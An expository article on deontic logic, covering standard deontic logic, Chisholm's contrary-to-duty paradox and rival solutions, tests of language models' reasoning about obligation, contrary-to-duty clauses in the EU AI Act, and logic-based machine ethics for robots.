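# Deontic logic and formal reasoning about obligation by language models

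## Obligation and permission in standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from a Greek word for what is binding. It deals with what follows from statements such as "you must", "you may" and "you must not", whereas ordinary logic deals with what follows from statements of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of someone who has borrowed a friend's car and has a duty to return it by noon. It follows that failing to return the car by noon is impermissible, and seeing this requires no knowledge of cars or friendship.

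Researchers now test language models on inferences of this sort. People ask these models what a contract requires or whether they owe someone an apology, so it matters whether the answers are consistent. Judging that requires a standard of correct reasoning about duties. The usual reference point is standard deontic logic (SDL), which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the most cited and most studied system in the field.

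### The two operators and the deontic square

Logicians write OA for "A is obligatory" and PA for "A is permitted", where A stands for a sentence such as "Ann returns the book". Each notion can be defined in terms of the other, using ¬ for "not". Something is permitted exactly when there is no duty to avoid it, so PA means ¬O¬A. Something is obligatory exactly when leaving it undone is not permitted, so OA means ¬P¬A. "A is forbidden" is written O¬A or, equivalently, ¬PA.

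"Permitted" here has a weaker meaning than it often does in conversation. If a host tells a guest "you may leave now", the guest will normally assume that staying is fine too, but PA means only that A is not forbidden. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called an act "indifferent" when both doing it and not doing it are permitted (PA and P¬A). His example was smoking in a train's smoking compartment, where one may smoke and may also not smoke. An obligatory act is also permitted, but it is not indifferent.

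Four of these statuses form the corners of a traditional diagram called the deontic square. Voting can illustrate all four, because countries and age groups differ in whether people must, may, need not or must not vote.

| Corner | In symbols | Everyday sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory (top left) | OA | You must vote. |
| Forbidden (top right) | O¬A, or ¬PA | You must not vote. |
| Permitted (bottom left) | PA, or ¬O¬A | You may vote. |
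| Omissible (bottom right) | P¬A, or ¬OA | You need not vote. |

Sentences at diagonally opposite corners contradict each other, so exactly one of "you must vote" and "you need not vote" is true. Each upper sentence implies the one below it. "You must vote" implies "you may vote", and "you must not vote" implies "you need not vote". The two upper sentences cannot both be true, but both are false when voting is optional. The two lower sentences cannot both be false.

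The diagonals of the square follow from the definitions alone. By rewriting each relation in terms of O, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the others are all equivalent to the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, ¬(OA ∧ O¬A). So a philosopher who believes in genuine moral dilemmas, where a person has a duty both to do something and not to do it, has to reject the sides of the square as well as the top.

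### From von Wright's paper to SDL

Scholars in the Islamic world and in medieval Europe noticed that "obligatory" and "permitted" behave much like "necessary" and "possible". Something is possible when its opposite is not necessary, and permitted when its opposite is not obligatory. The parallel fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people do not always do what they ought. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally built a symbolic system in 1926 that lost this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* recounts, his system made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case.

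Modern deontic logic starts with a paper that von Wright published in 1951. The reprinted version, von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1956), defines obligation in terms of permission. It holds that for any act, either the act or its negation is permitted, which is the no-conflict principle again. Von Wright defended this principle by appeal to ordinary language, in which we refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. His letters stood for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, whereas later logicians used letters for whole sentences. With sentences, one can write OA ∧ ¬A, "A ought to be so and is not", which describes a broken duty and which von Wright's first notation could not express.

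SDL adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if"):

- **Necessitation:** if A is a theorem, then OA is a theorem.
- **Axiom K:** O(A→B) → (OA → OB).
- **Axiom D:** OA → PA.

Logicians also call the system KD, after the axioms K and D. Under K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if it ought to be that Ann signs for a book if she borrows one, and she ought to borrow one, then she ought to sign for it. Under D, whatever is obligatory is permitted, which is the left side of the square. Since P means ¬O¬, D is equivalent to the no-conflict principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

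The rule of necessitation is odd because it makes every theorem obligatory. In SDL, for example, it is obligatory that it rains or does not rain. Libal and Pascucci (2019), in *Automated reasoning in normative detachment structures with ideal conditions*, point out that such a truth has no normative relevance, and von Wright declined from the start to count tautologies as duties. Most logicians accept the rule as a convenience, because it places SDL in a family of systems whose mathematics they understand well.

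If B follows logically from A, then A→B is a theorem, so necessitation gives O(A→B) and K gives OA → OB. Hence whatever follows from the content of a duty is itself a duty. If Ann ought to return the book and pay the fine, she ought to pay the fine. By the same step, a duty to post the letter implies a duty to post the letter or burn it, which is Ross's paradox. In SDL, OA and OB together also yield O(A ∧ B). Two conflicting duties, OA and O¬A, therefore yield O(A ∧ ¬A), so SDL cannot represent a conflict of duties without implying a duty to do the logically impossible.

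### Ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be, to define when a formula such as OA is true. A world is ideal relative to a given world if everything obligatory in the given world is done there. OA is true at a world when A holds in *every* world that is ideal relative to it, and PA is true when A holds in *at least one*. The only condition is seriality, which means that every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it.

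A model with two worlds illustrates this. Let A be "Ann returns the library book on Friday". In world 1 she keeps the book over the weekend, and in world 2 she returns it on Friday. Under the library's rules, world 2 is the only ideal world relative to both worlds. At world 1, OA is true because A holds in every ideal world, and PA is true because A holds in at least one. But A is false at world 1, so Ann is breaking her obligation there, and OA and not-A are both true without contradiction.

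To prove that OA → PA holds in general, suppose OA is true at an arbitrary world w. Then A holds in every world that is ideal from the standpoint of w. By seriality there is at least one such world, so A holds in at least one of them, which is what PA means.

Only seriality prevents Ann's duties from conflicting in this example. If world 2 is no longer ideal from the standpoint of world 1, and no other world replaces it, world 1 has no ideal worlds. "A holds in every ideal world" and "¬A holds in every ideal world" are then both vacuously true, so Ann has a duty to return the book and a duty to keep it, while PA is false. Axiom D excludes only the situation in which a world has no ideal worlds.

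Ideal worlds contain no overdue books, so they are a poor guide to what Ann should do once hers is overdue. Roderick Chisholm turned this weakness into a famous puzzle in 1963.

Other logics drop D on purpose. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) builds on Brian Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic, a weak system that allows conflicting duties. Each world has a collection of sets of worlds instead of one set of ideal worlds, and OA is true at a world when the set of worlds where A holds belongs to that world's collection. If a set belongs to the collection, so does every superset of it, and the empty set never belongs. Suppose Ann has also promised her brother that he can have the book all weekend. The collection for world 1 can then contain {world 2}, for the library's rule, and {world 1}, for the promise, so OA and O¬A are both true there. O(A ∧ ¬A) is false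 because no world satisfies A ∧ ¬A and the empty set is excluded. The logic can therefore describe the conflict without implying an impossible duty. But PA still means ¬O¬A, so PA is false while OA is true, and D fails. K must fail too, since it would let OA and O¬A together imply O(A ∧ ¬A).

### How researchers test a language model

A typical test item consists of a premise, a proposed conclusion and the question of whether the conclusion follows from the premise. For *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) wrote several hundred such items about obligation and permission and gave them to models using three common kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the problem. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, which in this study meant one for each pattern of inference. A chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction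 to write out the reasoning step by step before answering. Researchers then report the share of answers that match the gold labels, which are the answers the test's writers count as correct.

That share is easy to mistake for a measure of consistency. A test may measure any of at least three different properties.

One question is whether a reasoner's judgments about duties can all be true together. A theorem prover, a program that searches for or checks formal proofs, can settle this once somebody has put the judgments into symbols. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) translated sets of norms written in SDL into a form that the prover Hyper accepts, then used Hyper to determine whether any arrangement of worlds makes every norm in the set true. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) applies the idea to the moral answers of language models, writing each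 answer as a formula with an obligation operator and comparing the formulas.

The delicate step is translating the answers into formulas. In one example from *Incoherent by Design*, a first answer makes respect for the right to the truth an unconditional duty, while a second makes telling the truth *possibly* a duty under certain conditions. The paper counts this as a clash. Even if both formulas concern the same duty, as the paper assumes, they are compatible on any ordinary reading of "possibly", because an unconditional duty is also possibly a duty. To contradict the first answer, the second would have to mean that truth-telling is a duty *only* under those conditions, and its formula doesn't include that restriction.

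Another property is equal treatment, which means giving the same verdict on logically equivalent questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) measured something close to this for general logic, but not for duties. Gu and Chen wrote 350 questions and four rewordings of each, for example turning "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with its extra reasoning switched off, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, did so in 96.9%.

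The family score requires every answer to match its label, so a model that is wrong in the same way all five times also fails. This hardly affects GPT-5.4-mini, which missed about 1% of the originals, so nearly all its failures must be cases of unequal treatment. It affects the larger GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort much more. That model missed 7.1% of the originals and failed 13.4% of the families, so the original answer was wrong in roughly half of its failures.

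The remaining property is agreement with one chosen logic, which is what accuracy against gold labels measures when the labels come from that logic. It can come apart from the others even on a single pair of inferences:

- Ann must return the book on Friday; therefore she may return it on Friday.
- It is not the case that Ann may return the book on Friday; therefore it is not the case that she must.

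The two inferences are contrapositives (each is the other with its two parts swapped and negated), so either both are valid or neither is. SDL makes both valid. A reasoner might say that neither conclusion follows, but also believe that Ann must return the book and that she may. Those two beliefs can both be true, and the reasoner has treated equivalent inferences alike, but scores zero out of two against SDL. A second reasoner, who accepts the first inference and rejects the other, treats equivalent inferences differently but scores one out of two. Accuracy therefore ranks the less consistent reasoner higher. If the labels came from Chellas's logic, where OA → PA is not valid, the first reasoner would score two out of two.

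Formal normative consistency requires that a reasoner's judgments about duties can all hold together and that the reasoner treats logically equivalent inferences alike. It does not require accepting SDL. Equal treatment is less demanding in one respect, because the two inferences about Ann are equivalent in both SDL and Chellas's system, while conflicting duties are contradictory in SDL but acceptable in Chellas's system.

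Gold labels in tests of deontic reasoning do not always match SDL. Ozeki and colleagues tested basic deontic logic with eleven inference patterns. On three of them, all involving the word "or", the labels follow common intuition rather than SDL, so a program that implemented SDL correctly would lose marks on all three.

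## Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise. Logicians call a duty of this kind a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once someone has violated another duty. Chisholm's 1963 puzzle about such duties has four sentences:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
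- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

The four sentences in the story can all be true together, and none follows from the other three. A good translation into symbols should preserve both features, but no translation into SDL does.

### The contradiction in SDL

Let h stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells the neighbours he is coming". In Chisholm's wording the "ought" governs the whole conditional about going, but only the second half of the conditional about not going. The most literal translation copies this difference:

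1. O(h), a premise.
2. O(h→t), a premise.
3. ¬h → O(¬t), a premise.
4. ¬h, a premise.
5. O(h) → O(t), from line 2 by axiom K.
6. O(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬t), from line 6 by axiom D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Line 6 follows by deontic detachment, which infers a duty from a conditional duty and the claim that its condition is *obligatory*. Line 7 follows by factual detachment, which infers a duty from a conditional duty and the claim that its condition is *true*. People routinely use both. Here, deontic detachment gives Jones a duty to announce a visit, and factual detachment gives him a duty not to.

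Writing both conditionals in the same form, an obvious response to the paradox, makes one of the premises redundant. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won, 2021) goes through every combination and finds that only the literal translation avoids this. If both conditionals have the "ought" in the second half, the one about going becomes h → O(t), which follows from ¬h alone, because in classical logic a conditional with a false first half is true. By the same reasoning, Jones's staying at home would imply that if he goes, he ought to burn down the neighbours' house.

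Suppose the "ought" is placed in front of both conditionals. The one about not going becomes O(¬h→¬t), which follows from O(h) because Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if he does not go" is trivially true there. But O(¬h→t) follows for the same reason, so the premise gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays away.

Besides leading to a contradiction, the literal translation gives contrary-to-duty conditionals a different logical form from other conditional duties. José Carmo and Andrew Jones, logicians who have proposed a series of repairs, argue that the form should be the same. Kjos-Hanssen (1996) explains in *Models of the Chisholm set* that a sentence's form would otherwise depend on which duties people happen to have.

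### Gentle murder and the dog

The contradiction needs both kinds of detachment, so giving up either one blocks it. But a puzzle that Forrester published in 1984 leads to a contradiction without using deontic detachment. It has three premises: Smith ought not to kill; if Smith kills, Smith ought to kill gently; and Smith does kill. By factual detachment, Smith ought to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, and in SDL whatever follows from the content of a duty is also a duty, so Smith ought to kill. That contradicts the first premise.

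Other attempts to solve Chisholm's puzzle let duties change over time. Suppose Jones is out of town and the last train home leaves tonight. Until it leaves, he ought to go and ought to tell the neighbours he is coming. Once he has missed it, he ought not to tell them that. The conflicting duties never hold at the same moment, so there is no contradiction.

Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot answered this in 1996 with an example about rules for holiday cottages. There ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. There is a dog. These sentences produce the same contradiction in SDL, but none depends on a deadline. The cottage breaks the rule against dogs while it needs a sign. Won adds that the rule remains in force whether or not anyone can remove the dog. A solution based on time may work for Jones and the train,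 but it does not cover contrary-to-duty obligations in general.

### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic replaces the combination of O and "if" with a single two-place operator. O(B/A) means "given A, B is obligatory". The preference-based version, developed by Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1973, ranks worlds from better to worse. O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best of the worlds where A holds. An unconditional duty, O(B), is true when B holds in all the best worlds overall.

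Four worlds are enough for Jones, and this ranking fits the story:

| Rank | What Jones does | h | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes, and tells them he is coming | true | true |
| 2 | Goes without telling them | true | false |
| 3 | Stays away and says nothing | false | false |
| 4 | Stays away but tells them he is coming | false | true |

O(h) is true because Jones goes in the top-ranked world. O(t/h) is true because he tells them in world 1, the better of the two worlds where he goes. O(¬t/¬h) is true because he says nothing in world 3, which is better than world 4, the other world where he doesn't go. If the actual world is world 3, all four of Chisholm's sentences are true.

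The four statements are also independent. Moving world 3 to the top makes only the duty to help false. Swapping worlds 1 and 2 makes only the duty to tell false, and swapping worlds 3 and 4 makes only the duty not to tell false. The ranking does not determine which world is actual, so it leaves open whether Jones goes. A ranking can also handle the gentle murder case. If not killing ranks above killing gently, and killing gently above killing cruelly, then "do not kill" and "given that you kill, kill gently" are both true.

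This account makes factual detachment invalid. O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h are both true in the example, but O(¬t) is false, because Jones tells the neighbours in the best world overall. Deontic detachment remains valid. If A holds in all the best worlds, those worlds are also the best A-worlds, so anything obligatory given A holds in them. O(t) is therefore true, and even though Jones has stayed at home, the only unconditional conclusion about telling is that he ought to tell the neighbours he is coming.

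Won argues that no adjustment within this framework captures Jones's position. A good account should imply that he has broken his duty to help, that he now ought not to tell, and that these two facts do not leave him with a hard choice. Assuming that the actual world is always among the best worlds restores factual detachment, but it also implies that whatever ought to happen does happen, so Jones cannot have broken a duty.

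One could instead accept factual detachment and reject deontic detachment. O(h) and O(¬t) are then both true, so in the best worlds Jones goes to help without having told anyone. Prakken and Sergot named this result the "pragmatic oddity". In the cottage example, the best worlds would contain a sign warning of a dog, but no dog.

The ranking can be applied to only the worlds that are still available. Once Jones has missed the train, worlds 1 and 2 are ruled out and world 3 is the best one left, so he ought not to tell them. This advice is right, but restricting the ranking makes O(h) false, as if the duty to help had lapsed.

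Won proposes distinguishing two uses of "ought". One expresses a rule, which helps determine the ranking and still holds when broken. The other expresses a judgment about the best option that the facts leave open. "Jones ought to help" is then a rule and "Jones ought not to tell them" is a judgment, so the two cannot combine into a duty to help without telling. The distinction seems right, but English uses the same word for both, and Won relies on context to show which one a speaker means.

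### Actual and ideal duties

Another line of work builds a similar distinction into the logic. Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn divided worlds into ideal and sub-ideal ones, and held that something ought to be so only if it holds in every ideal world and fails in some sub-ideal world. Libal and Pascucci explain that Chisholm's sentences still led to the pragmatic oddity, and they avoid it by rewriting the first sentence as a duty that would hold in ideal circumstances. The rewritten sentence no longer implies that the neighbours get help in every world where people meet their actual duties.

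Carmo and Jones distinguish actual duties from ideal ones by what is still possible. Each world has a set of *actually* possible worlds, which lies inside a larger set of *potentially* possible ones. Actual duties are defined relative to the smaller set and ideal duties relative to the larger one. In either case, the set must include a world where the duty is not met, so nothing unavoidable can be a duty.

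Suppose it is settled that Jones will stay away. Then only worlds 3 and 4 are actually possible, though all four remain potentially possible. Jones has an actual duty not to tell and an ideal duty to help, and the logic defines a violation as an unmet ideal duty. Factual detachment holds only when the condition is settled and it is still open whether the duty will be met. If Jones is still at home but could catch the train, the duty not to tell does not follow.

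Deontic detachment is restricted too. Jones's ideal duty to help and his conditional duty to tell imply that he ideally ought to do both, but they do not in general imply a separate duty to tell.

This treatment of the story is attractive, but its details have proved hard to get right. Kjos-Hanssen's 1996 paper points out one odd consequence. If a war is unavoidable and someone has an actual duty to help old ladies across the street, that person also has an actual duty to see to it that there is a war and that old ladies get help.

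A more serious problem concerns how duties carry over from one set of available worlds, or context, to another. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd result from three principles of Carmo and Jones's most recent system:

- Whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on which worlds in that context satisfy it.
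- Whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory when they are combined.
- Whatever is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.

A student can get an A, B, C or D. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. In both cases the grade ought to be "A or C", so it also ought to be "A or C" given any of the four. If an A is out of reach, "A or C" is still possible, so it remains obligatory, and only a C can satisfy it. A student who cannot get an A therefore ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

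The argument applies directly to Jones, with worlds 1 to 4 in place of the four grades. "Given that he goes, he ought to tell" corresponds to the preference for A over B, and "given that he does not go, he ought not to tell" to the preference for C over D. It follows that if Jones is not going to do both, he ought to stay away and say nothing, even if he could go and help unannounced. But the duty to help also still applies when he won't do both, because he can still help. Jones therefore has both a duty to go and a duty to stay away, a conflict that nothing in Chisholm's story suggests.

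Kjos-Hanssen proves that the strongest version of Carmo and Jones's 1997 system has only three kinds of finite model. In one there are no obligations, in another nothing is ever forbidden, and in the third exactly one world is forbidden and the only duty is to avoid it. This version cannot describe Jones's situation, because his duty to help forbids both worlds 3 and 4, and his duty not to tell makes sense only if both exist. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) had already shown that the principle about narrower contexts conflicts with the others and proposed a way to resolve the conflict. The proofs in the 2026 paper are checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

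### Lists of norms

Norm-based logics start from an explicit list of rules and a procedure for applying them. In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), read "if a, then x is obligatory". The input is a description of the situation, and the output is what the norms require in it. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (Parent, 2026) describes the constrained version, which handles violations by removing norms. It finds the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input, and keeps only what follows from every one of these sets.

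For Jones the list has three norms: help, tell if you help, and do not tell if you do not help. If the input says nothing about what he does, all three apply, and the output is that he helps and tells. If the input is that he does not help, the norm requiring help conflicts with it and is removed. The other two remain, and the output is that he does not tell. Both kinds of detachment therefore work, as long as the result is consistent with the facts. But the duty to help disappears from the output exactly when Jones breaks it, so checking for a violation requires going back to the original list.

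Parent proves that a constrained procedure of this sort gives the same answers as ranking worlds by which norms they violate. In Jones's case, the output for the input "he does not go" matches what is true in the best worlds where he does not go. The two approaches agree on every conditional duty in the story. They differ on whether what Jones ought to do, given the facts, depends on the best worlds overall or on the best worlds that fit those facts.

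#### Exceptions and violations

Lists of norms are popular mainly because they handle exceptions well. In an example from John Horty, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. Under the ordinary ranking of worlds, these two rules wrongly imply that you ought not to be served asparagus, because in any world where you were, you would eat with your fingers and break the general rule. The parallel conclusion about murder is correct, because killing is forbidden. A logic therefore needs some way to distinguish exceptions from violations.

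Parent tests whether a specific rule overrides a general one by checking whether someone could still obey the general rule in the situation that triggers the specific one. Someone served asparagus can still refrain from using their fingers, so the asparagus rule is an exception that overrides the general rule. "Kill gently" does not override "do not kill", because someone who kills cannot at the same time refrain from killing.

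Parent's semantics adds a second ranking, which orders worlds by how *normal* they are. "Do not eat with your fingers" applies to the most normal worlds, where nobody is serving asparagus. The general rule therefore still holds, but it does not imply that asparagus is forbidden.

None of Jones's norms overrides another on this test, so the unconditional verdict is still that he ought to tell. The semantics also exposes a gap in the story, because world 2 breaks only the norm about telling, world 3 breaks only the norm about helping, and neither world ranks above the other. If Jones is not going to do both, he again has a duty to go and a duty to stay away. Parent leaves the ranking of norms by importance to future work.

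#### Default rules

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, treat norms as default rules, which apply when their conditions hold and nothing blocks them. In one example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture, worn in Jewish prayer) unless it is night. The system has separate rules for norms conditional on facts and norms conditional on duties, so whoever writes the norms chooses between factual and deontic detachment case by case.

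Suppose Jones's duty to help triggers the norm about telling, and the fact that he stays away triggers the norm about not telling. If the norms have no exceptions, they support two sets of duties, one to help and tell and the other to help and not tell. Piazza and Sabatini's reasoner is "credulous", meaning that it accepts any duty that belongs to at least one set, so it would accept each of the conflicting duties, though never both in the same set. Adding "unless he is not going" to the norm about telling would give a single answer, but then the person writing the norms would have resolved the conflict instead of the reasoner.

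#### Norms as constraints

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which rules generate candidate descriptions of the world and constraints eliminate the unacceptable ones. A duty to do p becomes a constraint that eliminates any description in which the program cannot establish p. Both ways of writing a conditional duty become the same constraint, so it no longer matters where the "ought" goes.

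The rule requires Jones to go unless the program establishes by other means that he does not. Once the program contains the fact that he does not go, this constraint no longer applies. The only description left is one where he stays away and says nothing, as the story requires. Gupta and colleagues treat the dog and the warning sign in the same way. Both kinds of detachment are available, and no contradiction arises because the program drops the violated duty first.

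This simplicity has drawbacks. If the program leaves open whether Jones goes, it allows two descriptions, one in which he goes and tells the neighbours he is coming, and one in which he stays away and says nothing. The program doesn't rank the first as better, so the duty to help has no effect. And if Jones stays away but tells the neighbours he is coming, the program allows no description at all unless the programmer adds another exemption. A useful logic of duties should be able to describe this case, because people who break one duty sometimes also break the duty that arises from it.

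### Contrary-to-duty clauses in the AI Act

Legislation contains many duties of this kind, because a law has to specify what happens when people break it. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) read the EU's AI Act to find out what a logic would need to express it. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 20(1), a provider with reason to think that a system it has put on the market does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

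Under Article 36(4), one organisation's failure creates a duty for another. If a notified body, which assesses whether AI systems conform, fails to meet the requirements that apply to it, the authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller put Article 20 into Chisholm's form by adding that a provider whose system complies must not take corrective action. They mention in a footnote that "need not" might be more appropriate. It probably is, since the quoted article does not forbid withdrawing a compliant product. Changing "must not" to "need not" removes the duty not to act, so Chisholm's contradiction disappears.

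SDL still fails for the same reason as in the gentle murder case. Correcting a non-conforming system implies that one exists, just as killing gently implies killing. So if the provider ought to correct its non-conforming system, it follows in SDL that such a system ought to exist, which contradicts the Act's main requirement.

The real clause also depends on what the provider has reason to believe, so a provider who reasonably but mistakenly believes that a system does not conform must act even though nobody has violated anything. Article 36 also contains the words "no longer", which refer to a change over time. In their first experiments, Lawniczak and Benzmüller leave out beliefs and time, and encode selected contrary-to-duty clauses in a logic of the Carmo and Jones type.

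### What counts as the right answer

Suppose a test presents Chisholm's four sentences and asks what follows. The answers depend on the logic:

| Approach | Ought Jones to tell? | Ought Jones not to tell? | Does he still have a duty to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL, literal translation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but everything follows from a contradiction |
| Ranking of worlds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carmo and Jones, with his absence settled | No | Yes, as an actual duty | Yes, as an ideal duty |
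| Constrained input/output logic, given his absence | No | Yes | Only in the original list |
| Answer set programming | No | Yes | No, the program drops it |
| Won's rules and judgments | No | Yes, as a judgment | Yes, as a rule |

A test's author can remove some of this disagreement by adding detail to the story. Won observes that if Jones has not left yet but still could, the natural conclusion is that he ought to go and ought to tell the neighbours. If he has missed the last train, he ought not to tell them. Chisholm's sentences don't specify whether Jones can still go, so two careful readers may imagine different situations and give different answers.

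Even when all the facts are settled, it is unclear whether a duty to help survives once helping is impossible, and whether "ought" refers to what would be ideal or to what Jones should do now. Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, think the puzzle still has no definitive solution because it combines several problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by whether they change the operator, the conditional, or the treatment of actions, agents or time. New solutions still appear, such as Rossi and Sprenger's (2025), which keeps a one-place "ought" but lets "if" statements have three truth values instead of two.

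The gold label for such a question therefore depends on the choice of logic. A language model that answers "Jones ought not to tell them" is marked wrong if the labels come from a ranking of worlds, but right if they come from constrained input/output logic. Some questions don't depend on this choice. The proposed repairs are all meant to make Chisholm's four sentences consistent, so a model that calls the story contradictory is wrong whichever repair the test's author prefers.

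## Machine ethics systems built on logic

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines whose choices are morally acceptable. Its researchers were writing duties into software as logical formulas long before language models existed. One of the most explicit programmes comes from a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that a robot should perform an action only if a proof shows that the action is permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected.

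### From an ethical code to a proof

The method starts with an ethical code, which is any collection of moral rules and principles, normally written in English. A hospital's code would also have to classify specific medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Engineers then choose a logic and translate the code into formulas of that logic.

Two further sets of formulas supply non-ethical background. One is an ontology, a vocabulary for the things the code presupposes, such as times, events, patients and medications, together with general truths about them. The other describes the robot's particular workplace, including, for example, the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover searches for proofs from all of these formulas together. If the prover cannot settle whether an action is permissible, the robot pauses while people investigate, using an interactive system that lets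 them query the prover themselves.

Bringsjord and colleagues aim to guarantee that robots take only permissible actions and perform every obligatory one, except where the available actions tie or conflict. Because people have to oversee the reasoning, the researchers want proofs that resemble ordinary mathematical arguments. Many automated theorem provers use resolution, a technique whose output few people can read.

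SDL does not suit this purpose well, because OA means that A ought to be the case without specifying who should bring it about. The 2006 paper therefore uses a logic that John Horty devised and Yuko Murakami axiomatised. This logic has one operator for "this agent sees to it that A" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that A".

### Trust from proofs and trust from tests

The main argument for all this work is that proof gives better grounds for trusting software than testing does. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, there are only two ways to establish that software deserves trust. The inductive way is to run it on test cases and trust it if it does well, and the deductive way is to prove that it will behave as expected. Software can pass every test and still fail the next time, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are.

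This is true of the reasoning, but the premises include facts about the hospital and its patients. A proof that a robot may give a drug because the patient has no allergy to it is only as reliable as the allergy record, and people trust such records because they have usually been right before. The deductive approach removes induction from the reasoning but still depends on it for these premises.

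Proofs completed before a robot starts work also cannot cover everything that happens once it is running. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, points out that a system that learns may acquire beliefs and goals that nobody foresaw, and that other agents can join or leave an open system at any time. Costantini proposes that the agent check selected conditions while running, at a frequency the designer sets, and take corrective measures when one fails. These checks complement the earlier proofs but cover only the conditions the designer thought to specify.

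### Two robots in intensive care

The 2006 paper illustrates the method with an imagined hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is regaining strength. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could end the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

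The best outcome is that neither robot does so. Delaying the drug is bad, ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst of all. There are four candidate codes, two of which extend the others:

| Code | Rule for R1 | Rule for R2 | Outcome if the robots comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | Worst or second worst |
| J* (J plus a rule for R2) | End life support | Delay the drug | Worst |
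| O | None | Do not delay the drug | Best or second worst |
| O* (O plus a rule for R1) | Do not end life support | Do not delay the drug | Best |

For each code, the overseers ask the prover whether the best outcome follows. The proof for O* is short:

1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not late.
3. O* also implies that R1 ought to see to it that life support continues.
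4. The robots meet these obligations.
5. Life support therefore continues and the drug arrives on time, which is the best outcome.

The answer for the other three codes is no. O fails because it leaves R1 free to end life support.

Step 4 needs an extra assumption, because in deontic logic an obligation does not imply that anyone meets it. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot is also obliged to see to it that it has that obligation. They treat the obligations in the example as stringent and leave the proof of this to human overseers working with the interactive system.

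Given that assumption, the conclusion nearly restates the premises. O* forbids both harmful actions, and the best outcome is by definition the one in which neither occurs. The demonstration is useful mainly because a computer can carry out every step, which would matter more with a code too long for anyone to check by eye. The preference for O* over J* comes from the ranking of outcomes, which the authors wrote by hand, and not from the logic, since the two are equally consistent.

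Furbach and colleagues later rebuilt the example in SDL because they considered Murakami's version of Horty's logic not essentially different. They gave the prover Hyper the codes and the ranking of outcomes, along with the claims that O* is in force and that the best outcome fails in at least one ideal world. Hyper showed that these formulas cannot all be true. The proof took 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including translation into Hyper's input format. Further tests showed that J, J* and O do not secure the best outcome. The same experiment appears on its own in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015).

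This version proves less than the original. If the best outcome occurs in every ideal world, then in SDL it *ought* to come about. Whether it does come about depends on whether the robots do their duty, and the SDL version has no assumption like the one in step 4. Furbach and colleagues conclude that O* "ensures" the best outcome, which is more than their formula establishes.

Neither version covers what to do after a violation. Bringsjord and colleagues call this the first of three problems for their method. They illustrate it with a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which Jones is a surgeon who ought to operate and ought to tell the patient so. Their two guarantees apply only where nobody has yet done wrong, but the robots will work with humans, who sometimes fail in their duties. The group's later logic uses a dyadic "ought" to block contradictions like the one in Chisholm's puzzle.

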